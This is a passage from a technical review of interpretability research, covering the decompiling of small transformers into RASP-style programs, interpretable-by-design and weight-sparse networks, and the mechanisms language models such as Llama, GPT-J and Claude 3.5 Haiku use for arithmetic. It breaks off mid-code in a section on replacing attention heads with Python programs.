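
This mechanism is called an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a text contains "Beats Music" and "Beats" appears again, an induction head makes "Music" more likely. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that records each position's previous token, as lines 1 and 2 do. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in language models in 2022. Zhou and colleagues had suggested that transformers would copy lists this way, and the decompiler found the mechanism without any hint that it was there.

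A harder version of the task allows single numbers to repeat but not pairs of neighboring numbers. Huang and colleagues decompiled one network at two points in its training on this task and got two different programs. After 3,300 steps, the network compared the current token and the one before it separately, then added the scores. After more training, an MLP layer combined three neighboring tokens into one variable, and the network then needed only one comparison. Its accuracy was almost the same at both points, so testing only its answers would not have revealed the change.

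### Counting brackets

Another network learned to check brackets nested up to four deep. At each position, it marks which of the opening bracket, closing bracket and end marker could come next. Its program has four lines. The first averages all the tokens so far, which gives the shares of start markers, opening brackets and closing brackets. The second applies a learned function to these shares, and the last two turn the result into a prediction.

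The software found no primitive for the learned function, so Huang and colleagues worked out its rule from sample inputs and outputs. The rule allows a closing bracket if there are more opening than closing brackets, and the end marker if the numbers are equal. It allows an opening bracket if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the share of start markers.

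The start marker is in the rule because averaging gives shares, while the depth limit is a count. There is always exactly one start marker, so its share shows how much a single token is worth. After `(()`, the shares are 1/4 for the start marker, 1/2 for opening brackets and 1/4 for closing brackets. The difference between the last two is 1/4, the value of one token, so one bracket is still open. In ordinary code, the procedure is:

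```
open = text.count("(") - text.count(")")
allowed = {"(": open < 4, ")": open > 0, "end": open == 0}
```

A network that had learned the same task with a maximum depth of two decompiled into a nine-line program, even though this version of the task is easier. The network gave opening and closing brackets unequal weights, and the rest of the program compensates for this. The length of a decompiled program therefore depends partly on what the particular network learned.

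### Which networks could they decompile?

Huang and colleagues trained networks on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. The networks trained on inputs of up to about 50 tokens, and the tests went up to 150. A network passed the test of length generalization if it got at least 90% of the longest inputs right. For each task, this table uses the network that generalized best:

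| | Generalized | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalize | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The nine languages vary greatly in difficulty. Three of the programs use no attention, and one of those, the program for the language of strings made only of 1s, always gives the same prediction.

Among the languages on which the transformers generalized, all five failures came from layer normalization. One of the five was the language that forbids three 0s in a row, which Weiss and colleagues had recovered from a recurrent network. The transformer classified every test string correctly, but it stopped working properly when the divisors in layer normalization were fixed.

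The largest reduction was for finding the most frequent letter in a text. The exact translation of a one-layer network has 56 lines and that of a four-layer network has 16,201,616, but both were reduced to the same three lines. The program averages the tokens to get each letter's share of the text, uses the shares as scores and chooses the highest. In Python, this could be written as `max(text, key=text.count)`. The 16 million figure exaggerates the reduction, since the four-layer network has only about 3 million weights. Still, it is striking that four layers with four heads each learned nothing more complicated than one layer did.

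### Do networks that generalize contain short programs?

Zhou and colleagues proposed the RASP length-generalization conjecture, which holds that a transformer trained on short inputs will tend to succeed on longer ones if a short RASP program solves the task at every length. For example, a short RASP program can copy a sequence of any length that has no repeated tokens.

Much of the theory behind this idea uses C-RASP, a counting-based version of the language. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) restates a theorem that limited-precision transformers of a given depth recognize exactly the languages that C-RASP programs of the same depth define. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), length generalization is guaranteed for tasks that have a C-RASP program, but only for an idealized learner. *On the Ability of Transformers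 to Verify Plans* (2026) shows that, for an extended version of C-RASP, the guarantee requires absolute position vectors if the program refers to relative positions. These results concern what transformers can compute or what an idealized learner would find, so they don't establish that a network trained in the ordinary way contains the program.

The main results for algorithmic tasks fit the conjecture very well. Huang and colleagues could decompile every network that generalized and none of the others, even when both kinds had trained on the same task. They failed to decompile the copying network after 1,400 training steps, when it got 99.9% of short inputs and 81% of the longest ones right. They succeeded once training was complete and it got over 99% of the longest inputs right.

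In another experiment, they trained ten networks from different random starting points on each of the eight tasks. Of these 80 networks, 56 generalized and 56 could be turned into programs, but the two groups were not identical. On one task, two networks yielded programs although none of the ten generalized. On another, all ten generalized but only seven yielded programs. Still, the programs were often consistent across networks. All ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter gave the same program, even though pruning had left seven different sets of connections.

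When their method fails on a network that doesn't generalize, Huang and colleagues treat the failure as a finding about the network rather than a flaw in the method. They argue that such a network probably relies on a collection of heuristics, so it contains no short program to extract.

That may be correct, but it risks circular reasoning. If the conjecture is the reason for believing that no short program exists, the failure to find one can't also be evidence for the conjecture. A decompiler that missed programs in messier networks would give the same results. Two of the three algorithmic tasks where decompilation failed are also poor tests, because the networks hadn't fully learned them even at training lengths. The network that checked whether a string had an even number of 1s got 93.9% right, and the one for binary addition got 50%. MIPS extracted binary addition, but from a recurrent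 network that had learned it perfectly.

One way to avoid this circularity is to look for a program only at lengths where the network works. Huang and colleagues tried this with six networks that handled at least 99.4% of inputs correctly at lengths up to 50 but did badly on the longest inputs. Three now yielded programs, so a network can follow a short program at familiar lengths and still fail at longer ones. Match accuracy for the other three stayed close to zero with fixed divisors. When Huang and colleagues left layer normalization unchanged in a separate test, most of the networks that had failed still needed a large share of their connections. Some networks therefore seem harder to simplify, and the treatment of layer normalization isn't the only reason.

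The evidence that many generalizing networks contain short programs is stronger than the evidence that other networks don't. The converted Tracr networks could provide a better test of the second claim, because they have realistic weights but are known to contain a program. Running the decompiler on them would show how often it misses one.

### From small networks to language models

The networks in these experiments had one to four layers and at most 256 numbers per vector, and each learned a single task. They represented each absolute position with its own learned vector, whereas current language models typically encode positions in other ways. Huang and colleagues chose this encoding because the theory of length generalization is most developed for it. They point out that many of the extracted programs don't use positions at all.

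They doubt that an entire language model would reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training text includes so much grammar and factual knowledge. The model might still contain short programs for particular tasks, as induction heads suggest, but they haven't tested their method on a language model.

Related work in 2026 has mostly addressed other parts of the problem. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues showed how to check C-RASP programs automatically with existing verification software. This could make extracted programs more useful for checking a network, since Michaud and colleagues had to write their proof for binary addition by hand. Jiang and colleagues also learn C-RASP programs from examples, and *The Shape of a Program* (2026) infers RASP programs from records of their execution, but neither method uses a trained network's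 weights. Other researchers avoid decompilation by training transformers whose parts convert directly into code.

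## Does it help to train the network so that it converts to code?

Huang and colleagues could not decompile some networks that had learned their tasks perfectly, and many of their extracted programs still contained tables of learned numbers. This is partly because ordinary training does not limit how a network arranges its computation. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts networks before training so that they can only learn computations that convert directly to Python. These networks are called Transformer Programs.

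A Transformer Program stores the output of each head and MLP layer as a separate named variable instead of adding it to a shared vector. Each attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. It learns a table that pairs every possible query with a single key, and copies the value from the nearest matching position. Some heads count the matching positions instead. A head that looks one position back turns into lines such as `if q_position == 4: return k_position == 3`. An MLP layer reads two variables and acts as a lookup table.

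Training adjusts numbers in small steps, but a head must either read a variable or not. Friedman and colleagues therefore started each head with a mixture of variables and gradually lowered a setting called the temperature, which divides the variables' scores before softmax turns them into shares. If two variables have scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 10 gives them shares of 52% and 48%. At a temperature of 0.1, the first variable gets more than 99.99%, so the head reads almost only that variable.

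On inputs of at most 16 tokens, the programs got over 99% of tokens right on five of seven tasks, but only 76% when listing letters by frequency. They did slightly better than a standard transformer at labeling names in news articles. On longer inputs with larger vocabularies, they did worse than standard transformers, by over 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues mainly blamed the training, because they could write perfect Transformer Programs by hand for many tasks that the networks failed to learn.

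Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained new Transformer Programs and scored them on whole answers. Their best initial program for addition got 75% of tokens right but only 2.7% of sums. Turning mixtures into definite choices can greatly reduce accuracy. One addition network got 90.5% of sums right while it could still use mixtures, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.2% right.

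The code helped Lee and colleagues find and explain errors. One program, which counts how often each number occurs in a list, had a perfect test score. But given seven 4s, it counted seven and answered six, because no training example had the answer seven and the program had no label for it. After they added examples with larger counts, five retrained networks were correct on all 335,922 lists of up to seven numbers, where each number was one of six possible values. Their programs for ranking numbers by frequency were each over 2,000 lines long, and the researchers could explain particular mistakes in them but not the whole algorithm.

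### Formulas instead of tables

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents the Discrete Transformer, which produces shorter programs. Each of its named variables holds a single number. An attention head copies one number from one position, and small sub-networks that each read only two numbers do all the arithmetic. The output is a weighted sum of all the variables. During training, the temperature falls from 10 to 0.1.

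This leaves only simple parts to identify. The software tests whether each head always reads from the same distance back, or always picks the largest or smallest of the last few numbers. For each sub-network, it records inputs and outputs and uses symbolic regression to find a formula. It then works backward from the output, drops variables with very small weights and replaces the rest with their formulas.

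One network learned the parity of the last two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. With x for the current bit and y for the previous one, the extracted code amounts to:

```
v = 3.57 * (y - 0.41) * (x - 0.41) - 0.61
output = -0.56 * v + 0.17 * x + 0.17 * y
```

Multiplying out the first line gives v = 3.57xy − 1.46x − 1.46y − 0.01. Multiplying that by −0.56 gives −2.00xy + 0.82x + 0.82y + 0.01, and the remaining terms bring the output to 0.99x + 0.99y − 2.00xy + 0.01. Apart from rounding in the printed numbers, this is:

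x + y − 2xy

The formula gives 0 for two 0s, 1 for a 0 and a 1, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for two 1s. A programmer would write `x ^ y`, which is equivalent for bits.

Zhang and colleagues tested 24 tasks on whole numbers, and the extracted programs were perfect on 20. These are the other four:

| Task | Program's accuracy | Network's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 99% | 0.025 |
| Balanced parentheses | 98% | 0.021 |
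| Binary division by 3 | 67% | 0.22 |
| Motion in a magnetic field | 2% | 112 |

On the 20 tasks with perfect programs, the network's error was below 0.001. The failures therefore seem to come from learning rather than extraction. On the magnetic task, the error was 112, which means the network's answers were typically off by more than 10, so it contained no correct algorithm to extract.

The limits on the network probably explain some of this. To compute a running total, the network can read its last answer and add the next number. To divide by 3, it also has to keep track of a remainder, which never appears in its answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that tasks like this, which pass information along a sequence, may need more layers as the sequence gets longer. Their benchmark networks had one or two layers.

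The choice of tasks also raised the score. Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, such as recognizing palindromes. MIPS, the automatic method for recurrent networks, solved 21 of the same 24 tasks but only 32 of its original 62, so the selected tasks were fairly easy. The Discrete Transformer has a clearer advantage on tasks with decimal numbers, which MIPS can't handle. It learned five such tasks, including a moving average and the height of a falling object, and the extracted formulas were accurate.

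Some of the programs work only at the length used in training. The one for running totals adds the current number to the number nine positions back. This works when the network reads ten inputs and then writes ten totals, because the next input is always nine positions before the latest total. With 12 inputs, it would add the wrong numbers.

### Removing most of the connections

Both designs have mostly produced programs for small, well-defined tasks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a looser restriction, which let them train general models of Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, this left about one weight in 1,000. Each neuron has so few connections that a person can follow them, though the result is a wiring diagram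 rather than code.

The models were tested on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, software searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do it when every other part was frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss on its training data.

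The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes, which are single neurons or similar units, and nine connections. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to an opening quotation mark. One signals that the mark is present, and the other signals which kind it is. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. Like the bracket-checking network that Huang and colleagues decompiled, it averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text, but it doesn't use the start marker to correct for the text's length. The average signal from two brackets is therefore ten times weaker in a text of 100 tokens than in a text of ten. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long nested list would make the model write one bracket instead of two, and this happened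 even with the rest of the model intact.

The search for small circuits can also mislead. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reports a replication with small models trained on children's stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, but the search also found circuits for behavior that the models didn't have. By removing enough parts, it had in effect built a new program from what was left of the model. In one test, the "correct" next word was "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. A circuit of about 30 nodes got over 95% of these right, while the sensible task of choosing "she" or "he" took about ten nodes.

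The author blames the search rather than sparse training. The author also set removed parts to zero instead of their average, which may have worsened the results. Gao and colleagues had checked that removing a circuit's nodes from the full model ruined the model's performance on the task. They acknowledge that their circuits would still fail stricter tests of faithfulness.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this problem by removing one weight at a time. A language model looked at where each removal changed the predictions and wrote a short Python function to describe those places. The researchers then tested the function on new text. The descriptions held up for 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model, but for only 0.4% of those from Pythia-70m, a small ordinary model. In a more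 closely matched pair of models, the figures were 9.6% and 1.5%. Sparse training therefore makes weights easier to understand, though most of the nonzero weights still have no short description that passes the test.

### What it costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models, even with 99.9% of their weights at zero, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Better software could narrow the gap, but they don't expect to close it.

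Size is the other limit. Larger sparse models balanced ability and readability better, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and GPT-2 has 1.5 billion. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, says that keeping larger models readable is still a challenge.

Limiting the number of active neurons may take fewer resources than removing weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer be active at a time. A language model wrote a description of each sampled neuron and used it to predict which new texts would activate that neuron. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons from an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The sparse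 model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to reach that loss. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reproduce the model's prediction almost fully. But each of these sets of neurons explains only one prediction, and this model too is tiny.

These methods currently do little to reduce the computation needed for answers, except on tasks that a few lines of ordinary code could do. They are more useful for research, if the findings also apply to ordinary networks.

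### Do ordinary networks work the same way?

The design of a constrained network can determine which algorithm it learns. The Discrete Transformer normally finds the larger of two numbers by computing y + max(0, x − y). When Zhang and colleagues removed the sub-networks that do arithmetic, the model learned to select the larger number with an attention head instead. Both programs are correct, so we can't tell from either one how an ordinary transformer would do the task.

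Sorting provides a more direct comparison. Friedman and colleagues examined a Transformer Program of about 300 lines that sorts short lists using a collection of heuristics. For example, one head looks for a 1 when filling the first places and for a 4 when filling later ones. Huang and colleagues decompiled an ordinary transformer into a five-line program that repeatedly finds the next number in order. The lists had different lengths, which may account for part of the difference, but the first program does not correctly describe the second network.

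There is better evidence that weight-sparse models resemble ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues found that both kinds have trouble with largely the same tokens, though possibly for different reasons. The trick with long lists provides more specific evidence. It also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that they average over brackets too.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model together with an ordinary one, adding "bridges" that translate between their internal vectors at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used hand-picked signals in four-layer models, and the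 sparse model was also trained to match the ordinary one.

Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP layer to imitate one of their sparse layers. Each neuron in the ordinary layer combined about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. An ordinary network could therefore carry out much the same computation as a readable one without having readable neurons. The experiment can't show whether an ordinary network would learn that computation without a sparse layer to imitate.

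## What procedures do language models use for arithmetic?

Networks designed to be readable give only indirect evidence about ordinary language models. Arithmetic allows a more direct test, because the right algorithm is well known and researchers can compare it with what they find in the weights. An ordinary model learns to add from text, without training specifically for addition, and it uses the same weights that handle grammar and geography.

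Most experiments use prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and count only the next token as the answer, so the model can't write out its steps. Many models have a single token for each small whole number. In Llama3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, 226 is one token, and nothing in the input shows that its digits are 2, 2 and 6. A model that added column by column, as children do, would first have to recover those digits.

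### Where the calculation happens

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used activation patching to study Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They ran a model on one prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved the output of each attention head and MLP layer. They then ran it on "226 − 68 =", replaced the output of one head or layer with the saved one, and measured how far the probabilities shifted from 158 toward 38, since a large shift means that the head or layer matters.

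Only a few attention heads mattered for arithmetic, and each copied one of the numbers or the operator to the last position. The middle and upper MLP layers then did most of the remaining computation at that position. In Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers, a simple classifier could not extract the right answer from the vector at the last position until about layer 16.

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether these parts formed a complete circuit by setting every other part to its average output. On a scale where the full model scores 1 and a model with every part averaged scores 0, the circuit scored 0.96. This shows where the model does the calculation but doesn't explain how, especially since the circuit includes most of the MLP layers.

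### Rules that vote

About 200 neurons, or 1.5%, in each of the middle and upper MLP layers were enough to get the answers right. Many of them follow simple rules. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number, or when the two numbers are equal.

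Several rules together can pick out the answer, even though no single rule does. Suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, a second boosts numbers ending in 8, and a third boosts results from 130 to 165. Only 158 is boosted by all three.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule, counting a match if a neuron's activity overlapped enough with what the rule predicted. They chose the types after looking at the neurons, so a different list might have fitted too.

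Switching off neurons gave stronger evidence. Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on prompts to which that rule applied, and by less on other prompts. The model still answered many prompts correctly because each answer depends on several types of rule. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match the rules for each prompt, reduced accuracy almost to zero.

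This was true throughout the part of Pythia's training they examined, from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The rules accumulated gradually, with no sign of having replaced an earlier method. The mistakes were harder to explain. Prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than prompts it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support.

### Numbers on a helix

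In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) started with how models represent numbers. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

The vector for a number turned out to contain a part that grows steadily with the number, plus waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a wave with a period of 100 to this description. Each wave works like the hand of a dial. The hand with a period of 10 returns to the same place every ten numbers, so its position shows the last digit. This circular motion combined with the steady growth makes a helix.

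In principle, a model could then add two numbers by adding their angles on each dial, like the small networks trained on modular addition. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Total | What the total shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | the sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | it is about 95 |

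As in the small networks, one circle isn't enough to identify the sum precisely. Neighboring sums are only 3.6 degrees apart on the last circle, so with a little noise it gives only an approximate sum.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted the vector for the right number partway through the model's computation. This raised the right answer's score by 8.34. Inserting only the fitted helix, which describes a number with nine quantities, raised it by 7.21, while inserting a fit based on powers of the number raised it by 3.09. The helix did less well on other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, where a general-purpose summary of the vector worked better.

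They also traced the steps in GPT-J. Attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two helices to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. Replacing the inputs of the most important neurons with formulas made of lines and waves with the four periods preserved about 75% of the performance.

They could not find the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that the model uses the same trigonometric identities as the small networks, but they could not isolate this in the weights. The evidence that models represent numbers on circles is therefore much better than the evidence that they rotate those circles. The dispute over the Clock and the Pizza in one-layer networks concerns the same step.

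### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers worked through this sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found that the model calculates a rough size and an exact last digit side by side:

1. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates "the sum ends in 5".
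2. Features for "near 36" and "near 60" activate "the sum is near 92".
3. Later features combine the two results. Among numbers ending in 5, the closest to 92 is 95.

A medium-precision path also contributes. The rough estimate can be off by up to 4 in either direction without changing the answer, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart.

The features for pairs of digits work like entries in an addition table. The model needs this intermediate step because a feature adds up its inputs and becomes active when the total passes a threshold. Suppose a feature received separate inputs for the two numbers and had to detect every sum equal to 5. It would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, those two cases contain the same four inputs as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the two correct sums and the two wrong sums have the same combined total, and at least one of the wrong sums would activate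 the feature too.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. By that logic, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiments are clearer evidence that there are two separate paths than they are for every detail of how each path works.

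When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the textbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But the researchers found the same parallel paths as before.

### How the researchers found the paths

They used an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another and the answer on a single prompt. The first step in making one is to build a replacement model, in which features replace the MLP neurons, as in the Dallas example. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The features are trained to reproduce the original MLP outputs with few features active at a time. For Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues report that about 235 of the 30 million features were active per token and that the outputs still had an error of 21.7%.

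In a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original for 50% of the test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so that easy cases wouldn't inflate the score.

For each prompt, the researchers therefore add a correction wherever the replacement differs from the original. They also copy the original's attention shares and the divisors in its normalization steps. The output now matches the original's exactly, but only because of the corrections. With the attention shares and divisors fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is the first feature's activity multiplied by a constant, and the effects add up. Each effect becomes an arrow in the graph. Software then removes the less important features, typically cutting the number of features tenfold while losing about 20% of the explained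 behavior.

Because the attention shares are copied, the graph can't explain why a head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph showed that the model answered B because a feature had marked B as correct, but not how the model had connected B with 1945. The corrections also leave gaps. In a deliberately garbled request for malicious code, corrections accounted for almost everything in the graph at the garbled words, so the researchers couldn't trace the model's refusal to its cause.

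Even a complete graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same result as the original model in a different way. When Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature, the effects one layer later were similar in both models, but they diverged over further layers. The method succeeds on only about one prompt in four, partly because of these problems.

### One mechanism or several?

The findings of the first two studies are easier to reconcile than their titles, which seem to contradict each other on whether models use an algorithm. A neuron that promotes results ending in 5 follows a rule, but its activity also repeats every ten numbers, so it can be represented as a position on a dial. A neuron that promotes results within a range gives the result's approximate size. Ameisen and colleagues found features resembling both kinds of neuron and called the whole a "graph of heuristics"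 because the simple rules feed into more precise ones.

The best evidence for a connection between calendar questions and ordinary addition comes from Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model seems to turn August into 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 into February. When they transferred the part of the model's internal vector holding the result into an ordinary addition prompt, the model never answered with a month. It gave the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct.

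Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that contribute to this addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The neurons fall into groups with different periods, and each neuron's output changes the dial whose period matches its own. The neurons can therefore be described both as rules about remainders and as parts of a system of dials. But moving the dials changed the model's answers only when the researchers made the signals ten times stronger than normal, which suggests that other parts of the vector also carry information about the sum.

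Other work also suggests that models handle size and remainder separately. According to *Close enough?* (2026), a study of errors in multiplication, Zhou, Fu and colleagues reported in 2024 that MLP layers use slow waves for approximate size and attention layers use fast waves for remainders. However, Nikankin and colleagues point out that the 2024 work used models with extra training on arithmetic. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that neurons in three Llama models mostly followed the same kinds of rule whether the problem appeared in symbols, words or code, though less consistently for division.

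Some differences between the findings remain. Ameisen and colleagues found important features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, which waves can't describe well. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. *Close enough?* also cites Baeumel and colleagues, who found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, which divides the work differently. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that the term "the addition circuit" is misleading because addition uses a set of interacting mechanisms rather than a single one.

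The studies seem mostly to describe the same system at different levels, but no study has shown that the levels fit together completely in one model. The addition table and the rotation could be the same step. Looking up 6 and 9 in the table gives 5, as does adding their angles on a dial with ten positions, and we can't tell from the representation alone which of the two the model does.

### Longer sums

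When a number takes up several tokens, a model also has to estimate the carry in advance, because it writes the highest digit before it has worked out the lower ones. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied how Qwen3-4B, a newer model from Alibaba, adds three ten-digit numbers, and found that the model seems to represent the carry as a continuous quantity.

In a shorter sum, 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and contributes 1.4 to the carry into the hundreds column, and the ones column adds up to 11 and contributes 0.11. The total, 1.51, rounds down to a carry of 1. The hundreds column adds up to 5, so the hundreds digit is 6, and the full answer is 651.

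If the total were 1.98 instead, a small amount of noise could push it past 2, and the digit would be one too high. Wen and colleagues found that errors become more common near these thresholds. They could often read the correct digit from the model's internal vector even when the model wrote the wrong one, and they used such signals to correct some answers as the model ran. The recurrent network from which MIPS extracted binary addition avoided this problem because it read the lowest digits first and stored the carry as a clear 0 or 1.

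### Fitting a formula to the answers

Symbolic regression can also be applied to a model's inputs and outputs without examining its weights. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, four tasks: adding three-digit numbers, multiplying them, counting the 1s in a string of six binary digits, and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The model could write out its steps. The researchers then searched for formulas that linked the questions to its final answers.

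The search produces a list of candidates, from short and inaccurate to long and accurate. The correct formula was on the list for every task except counting. But the software selects the formula with the best trade-off between accuracy and length, and in each case it chose one with extra terms. For a × b, the selected formula was:

b × (a + 1 / (1.66 − 31.3 sin a))

For 484 × 726, this gives about 351,219 instead of 351,384. Tan and colleagues interpret the extra terms as systematic errors in the model's arithmetic. That is possible, but the sine of a whole number has no obvious connection with decimal digits, so the sine term may only be fitting a few wrong answers. It would have to predict mistakes on new problems to count as a description of the model.

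Tan and colleagues suggest that counting failed because transformers with limited precision can't count exactly in arbitrarily long inputs. This explanation is weak because there are only 64 strings of six binary digits. In any case, the formulas describe the model's answers, not the steps that produced them.

### The program and the adder

A program based on the Anthropic findings might look like this:

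```
def add(a, b):
    rough = about(a) + about(b)             # 36 + 59: near 92
    last = DIGIT_TABLE[a % 10][b % 10]      # 6 and 9: 5
    candidates = range(last, 200, 10)       # 5, 15, 25, ...
    return min(candidates, key=lambda c: abs(c - rough))
```

This program is a simplification, and most of the difficulty is in the function `about`. If `about` returned the exact numbers, the program would always be right but pointless, because `rough` would already be the answer. If it gave 89 for this sum, the program would return 85. A faithful version would have to reproduce the model's actual estimate for every pair of numbers, even when that estimate is bad.

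A program that copied a language model's procedure for addition would be much longer than `a + b`. Ameisen and colleagues count 2,931 features that are prominent in two-digit addition in their 18-layer model. The program would also need far more computation. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark kept the most important 1% of neurons, 4,587 in all, and replaced the rest with their averages. The model could still complete 80% of prompts. Those neurons alone need about 38 million multiplications for each sum, while `a + b` needs one addition and is always right.

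Replacing the model's method with `a + b` would therefore improve the arithmetic, but a program also needs a way to determine when to add. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 and 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal began ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a year ending in 5. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The citation contains no explicit addition problem, and they have not yet explained how the model detects that addition is needed.

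Attribution graphs can show steps in tasks that have no known algorithm. Features for possible final words, such as "rabbit" and "habit", were active before Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, and suppressing them changed how the line ended. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning in about half of the poems they examined. In a medical example, features for preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, led the model to ask about visual disturbances. Without those features, it asked about loss of appetite.

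The procedures for poems and diagnoses would be much harder to write as code. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check a feature on all 10,000 possible inputs. Before that check, they thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 detected any sum ending in 5, because a 5 usually followed in the text samples they had looked at. Poems and diagnoses have no complete list of inputs to check, so a similar mistake would be harder to find.

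## Can parts of a working language model be replaced by code?

The addition program in the last section describes a model's method but doesn't run inside the model. Replacing part of the model is a harder test, because the replacement's output feeds into every later layer. Three research groups have tried this. One replaced attention heads with Python programs, another replaced MLP layers with formulas, and the third replaced part of an MLP layer with descriptions in English.

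A small loss of quality shows that a replacement works only if deleting the part would cause a larger loss, because language models often perform well without some of their parts. Suppose a replacement raises a model's perplexity from 10 to 11. If deleting the part would raise it to 20, the replacement preserves most of the part's contribution, but if deleting the part would also raise it to 11, the replacement does nothing useful.

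### Python programs for attention heads

An attention head determines where each token reads from and what information it brings back. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, wrote code for the first of these jobs only. A head's attention shares form a table, with a row for each token and a column for each token it could read from. Their programs take in the text and return such a table. For a head that always reads from the first token, the program could be as short as this:

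```
def attention_table(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    table = np.zeros((n, n))
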